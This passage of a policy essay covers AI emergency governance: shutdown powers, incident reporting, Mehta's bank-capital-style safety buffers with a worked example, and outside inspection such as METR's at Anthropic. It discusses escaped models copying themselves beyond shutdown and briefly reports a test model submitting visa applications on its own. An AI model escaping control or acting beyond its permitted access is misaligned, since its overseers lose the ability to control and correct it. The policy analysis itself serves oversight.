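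Fallbacks also become less reliable as technology improves. If hospitals and utilities hand more work to AI, fewer employees will remember how to do it themselves. Regular practice would help, but it is an expense that managers can easily cut.

Governments can also try to fix software flaws before attackers find them. CGTN (2026) reported that a June 2026 executive order directed the Treasury and two security agencies to set up an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse", which finds and fixes these flaws with companies that run critical infrastructure. Companies join voluntarily.

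### Who could switch a model off?

Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to make developers restrict or withdraw a general-purpose model. American officials have no comparable power designed for AI. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) points out that neither of the two federal agencies best placed to collect reports of AI incidents can require them. The president might try to use a 1934 law that allows the closure of communications facilities when war threatens, but nobody knows whether a court would apply it to a data centre.

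A developer or its cloud provider would probably turn off a dangerous model after a phone call. That works while the model runs only on computers they control. If one copy escapes and the number of copies doubles every hour, a shutdown order would have to reach 8 copies after three hours and about 4,000 after twelve, perhaps in dozens of countries. No order can reach every copy of a model that people can download freely. In 2025 RAND examined last-resort measures, including shutting down the global internet, against an AI system that had spread around the world, and found none promising.

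Officials may also hesitate because a shutdown itself does harm. If hospitals, banks and airlines depend on the model, turning it off causes the kind of outage that a backstop would be meant to pay for. Roosevelt could close every bank in 1933 because people could manage for a week on cash, credit and improvised local money. A government that wants the option of turning off a widely used model therefore needs to have fallbacks in place beforehand. Money could help, since officials would find it easier to order a shutdown if they could compensate the businesses it hurt.

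### Plans and exercises

Several plans for AI emergencies exist, but few have had a real test. The US cybersecurity agency CISA ran two exercises with AI companies in 2024 and the following January published a playbook on what information companies and the government should share after a cyber incident involving AI. Sharing is voluntary, and the playbook was not written for a model that escapes control. The US government's 2025 AI Action Plan called for adding AI to existing federal procedures for responding to cyberattacks. China's national emergency plan, revised the same year, also mentions AI risks.

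Researchers have gone further on paper. Akash Wasil and colleagues examined in 2024 how well the federal government could detect and respond to loss of control, stolen models and AI-assisted biological weapons. In 2025, researchers at RAND proposed procedures for detecting a loss of control, alerting the right people and containing the system. No government appears to have rehearsed these procedures. RAND has also run games in which players stand in for the president's security advisers. In one, AI agents launched a crippling cyberattack, and the players spent much of the discussion on who was behind it, a question that might delay a real team by hours or days.

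The Trump administration's AI task force is building a system for developers to give early warning of breaches, hacks and other problems. Its first case involved an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). At its first official meeting, on 15 October 2026, the task force commissioned the president's science advisers to report on AI risks but did not discuss new laws or rules.

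California requires frontier developers to report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. Because these deadlines start at discovery, they don't shorten the time it takes to notice a problem. Anthropic took seven months to discover what an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had done.

An incident could also cross borders. If an escaped American model damaged China's power grid, Chinese leaders might take it for an attack. In September 2026 the United States announced a dialogue with China about AI and a channel for AI incidents. Such links can save time. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, American officials needed almost 12 hours to receive and decode one message from the Soviet leader, and the two countries set up a hotline the next year.

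But a channel works only if one government calls and the other answers. In February 2023, after an American jet shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. A government may also prefer to hide an accident. The Soviet Union announced the Chernobyl disaster only after a Swedish power plant detected the radiation two days later. Neither the United States nor China appears to have said publicly how the AI channel works or whether anyone has tested it.

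### Safety buffers modelled on bank capital

Since these responses may come too late, a government could require protection in advance. Banks already work under such rules. The Basel standards, which regulators from many countries agree on, tie the capital a bank must hold to the risk of its assets. A loan of 100 to an ordinary company typically requires capital of at least 8, while a loan of 100 to a safe government may require none.

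Mehta proposes similar rules for models that developers use inside their own companies, where the most capable versions usually appear first. The more dangerous a model might be, the stronger the safeguards it would need. Three measures determine how strong:

- **Effective Compute-at-Risk** estimates how much damage a model could do if it misbehaved. It multiplies the computing power used in training by two scores between 0 and 1, one for how independently the model can act and one for how many people and systems it can reach.
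- **Cumulative Red-Team Hours** counts the time experts have spent trying to make the model misbehave. Hours count for more if the testers are independent and have deeper access.
- **The Alignment Robustness Score** runs from 0 to 1 and measures how consistently the model behaves safely under pressure.

Mehta works through an imaginary research agent trained with 3 × 10²⁶ calculations. With a score of 0.70 for independence and 0.15 for reach, its compute at risk is

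3 × 10²⁶ × 0.70 × 0.15 = 3.15 × 10²⁵

But the developer has revealed only part of what the agent can access, so the regulator uses the top of the plausible range for each score, 0.85 and 0.25. This raises the result to 6.4 × 10²⁵, which is above the 5 × 10²⁵ threshold for the strictest rules. The developer therefore faces those rules because it withheld information.

The strictest rules require 1,000 weighted hours of testing. The agent has had 1,680 hours, but most of them count for little.

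| Testers | Hours | Weight for independence | Weight for access | Hours that count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own team | 1,200 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 360 |
| Outside contractor | 400 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 196 |
| Government institute | 80 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 32 |
| Total | 1,680 | | | 588 |

The shortfall is 412 hours. The developer's own team would need almost 1,400 more hours to make it up, while the government institute would need 1,030 with its present access and only 412 with full access. The rule gives the developer a reason to give outsiders access. The agent also scores 0.62 for robustness, below the required 0.75. Until it reaches that score, the developer has to isolate it from most networks, stop it from changing production software, give it no new users or tools, and pay for an independent evaluation. These thresholds are illustrative, and nobody has tried the system yet.

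Bank capital absorbs losses, but Mehta's buffers, such as hours of testing, cannot pay for damage after an accident. They mostly lower the chance of harm, and some would also limit its size. For example, cutting the agent's reach from 0.25 to 0.10 would reduce its compute at risk by 60%, though the damage might not fall in proportion.

Mehta accepts that AI has no lender of last resort and that nothing could fill that role once a dangerous system had spread. Mehta also admits that AI risk has no balance sheet to audit and no market price, and that the paper's ratios might give false assurance. That worry seems justified because multiplying two rough scores produces a number that looks much more exact than it is. The estimates could still be useful if developers had to write down what a model can reach and outsiders could challenge what they wrote.

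Another part of Mehta's proposal comes closer to a reserve. Developers would prepare plans for shutting down a model, similar to the "living wills" in which large banks must explain how they could be wound up safely. Writing these plans would show which services depend on the model before anyone has to turn it off. Anthropic's early safety policy included commitments to pause under certain conditions, but a 2026 revision replaced them with roadmaps and risk reports. Voluntary commitments offer little protection if the developer can drop them when they become inconvenient.

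### Why banks let inspectors in

Banks give their supervisors extraordinary access. Examiners can read internal documents, question staff and order a bank to change how it operates. In 2014 the Federal Reserve had 15 to 20 people working full time on each of the eight largest American banks. In return, banks get deposit insurance and can borrow from the central bank in an emergency.

Both sides have a reason to keep the bargain. A bank that lost its deposit insurance would soon lose its depositors, so it can hardly refuse to let examiners in. The government has a reason to send them because a public body pays first if an insured bank fails. Even so, supervision often falls short. According to the Federal Reserve's own review, Silicon Valley Bank had 31 open warnings from its supervisors when it collapsed, about three times as many as similar banks.

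A government that refuses to backstop AI companies has less to offer them. It can still give them contracts, faster permits for data centres and power lines, and help against foreign spies. These are valuable, but a developer with millions of private customers could survive without most of them. Limits on liability would be worth more to developers, but would reduce the compensation that future victims could recover.

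But governments can require inspection without a bargain. They inspect drug factories, aircraft and restaurants without promising to cover their losses, and a company that refuses loses the right to operate. Congress could require the same of AI developers. The U.S. House of Representatives' draft *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) includes a part on independent verification. Under the bank bargain, the government also has its own money at risk, and firms want to stay in the system.

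### Inspection by invitation

For now, American AI companies choose how much the government and outside inspectors see. The June 2026 executive order lets the government examine the most advanced models for up to a month before release, but only if the developer agrees (Newsday, 2026). The details of that review were confidential, and in September a group of advocates asked the president to publish them (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026).

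Anthropic has gone furthest in admitting outsiders. In October 2026 it gave six employees of METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, company equipment, office space and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company wants to be publicly accountable but cannot publish everything, since some of the information would help criminals or competitors. Anthropic compared the arrangement to regulators placing examiners inside large banks. METR can publish its findings without Anthropic's approval, although Anthropic can require it to remove certain kinds of information.

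Because of those removals, readers of the first results have to take much of the reasoning on trust. In November METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to the assessment, Anthropic had the right to remove anything that was not already public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still state its main conclusions and disclose that evidence was missing.

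Bank examiners also keep most of their findings secret, but they can act on them, while METR cannot order Anthropic to change anything. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) argues that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has, that METR has too few staff, and that it has social ties to the people it evaluates, which METR itself has disclosed. The point about authority is hard to answer. The point about staff is weaker than it was, since METR raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. METR also has some influence even without legal power, because outsiders would notice if Anthropic ended the arrangement after a critical report.

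Inspectors can also create a new risk, because anyone who wants a developer's secrets can attack the inspectors instead. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026, though it believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive.

The other large developers have promised something vaguer. In September, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed an accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Trump called it "morally binding". On 3 December the companies agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. They also aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance by then (The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external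 auditor*).

These dates make it possible to check whether each company has hired an auditor, but they don't ensure that the audits are useful. The pledges remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). A company that hires an auditor on 31 December and gives it very little access would still meet the hiring deadline. An auditor that found a serious danger could tell the company's board, but the accord gives no official the power to act on the warning. The task force has until about mid-February 2027 to settle how the government should handle AI, and it could propose such a power then.
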